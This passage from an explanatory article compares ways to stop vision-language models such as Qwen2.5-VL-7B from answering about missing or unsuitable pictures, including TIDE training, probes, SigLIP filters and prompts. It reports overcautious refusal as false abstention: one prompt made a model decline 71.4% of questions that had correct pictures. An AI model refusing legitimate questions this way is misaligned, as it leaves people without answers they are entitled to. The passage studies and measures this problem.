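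Reversing the order of the stages can undo most of the training. When the first stage came last, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate was between 50.9% and 57.6% in the four runs, higher than before any training. The model still recognised black pictures but no longer rejected wrong ones, probably because changing the projector altered the inputs that the language model had learned to judge. Some other models, including Gemma 3 12B, did as well or better with the stages reversed. The Qwen result shows that later training can remove a model's ability to decline even when that training includes no answers. OpenAI hasn't reported whether something similar happened between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

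TIDE seems to help with the conflict over output formats that affected GPT-5.2. An instruction to answer directly doubled the mirage rate of the released Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but after both stages of training, the same instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

### Checks that leave the model unchanged

Software can detect a missing attachment by checking whether the request contains one, but it needs other methods to tell whether a picture suits the question. One option is to run the model with and without the picture and compare the answers. If the answers match, the picture may not have affected them.

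This check works poorly when the model can often guess the answer. On ReXVQA questions, the five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested without further training averaged 61% correct without the picture and 74% with it. The models must therefore have given the same correct answer both times on at least 35% of the questions. A rule that rejected every unchanged answer would discard at least that share of answers about correct pictures. On DocVQA, where accuracy was 12% without the picture and 89% with it, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 1%.

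Comparing probabilities would reduce this problem. The patient's own X-ray might raise the model's confidence in "no fracture" from 70% to 99% without changing the answer. But another patient's normal X-ray could do the same, because the comparison measures whether a picture influenced the answer, not whether it was the right picture.

Ben-Levi and colleagues' probes, whose labels come from comparing replies with and without the image, also did worse than training. When Ahmed and colleagues used these probes to filter Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, the mirage rate was 13.1% according to the judge that reads only replies. TIDE's second stage alone reduced the rate to 6.4% and preserved more correct answers (50.6% against 39.4%).

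Other filters came closer. One rejects a picture if SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, finds that it fits the question poorly. Another uses a probe on the model's activations. The table compares them with one run of TIDE, using a different judge of correctness from the one above:

| Method | Mirage rate | False abstention | Correct answers on correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE, both stages | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
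| SigLIP filter | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Activation probe | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |

The filters prevented about as many mirages as TIDE but left fewer correct answers, partly because a filter can only discard answers, while training can also improve them. Filters also depend more on the original model, since any unsuitable picture they miss may still lead to a mirage. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest initial mirage rate of the ten models. When the researchers also matched the SigLIP filter to TIDE's false abstention rate on the other models, TIDE had clearly fewer mirages in 9 of 13 comparisons, and the filter had clearly fewer in one.

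Prompts were the easiest remedy to apply, but they caused the most false abstentions. Instructing Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when the picture didn't support the question lowered its mirage rate to 7.0%, but the model also declined to answer 38.0% of questions with correct pictures. Asking it to classify the picture before answering lowered the mirage rate to 0.8% and raised the false abstention rate to 71.4%.
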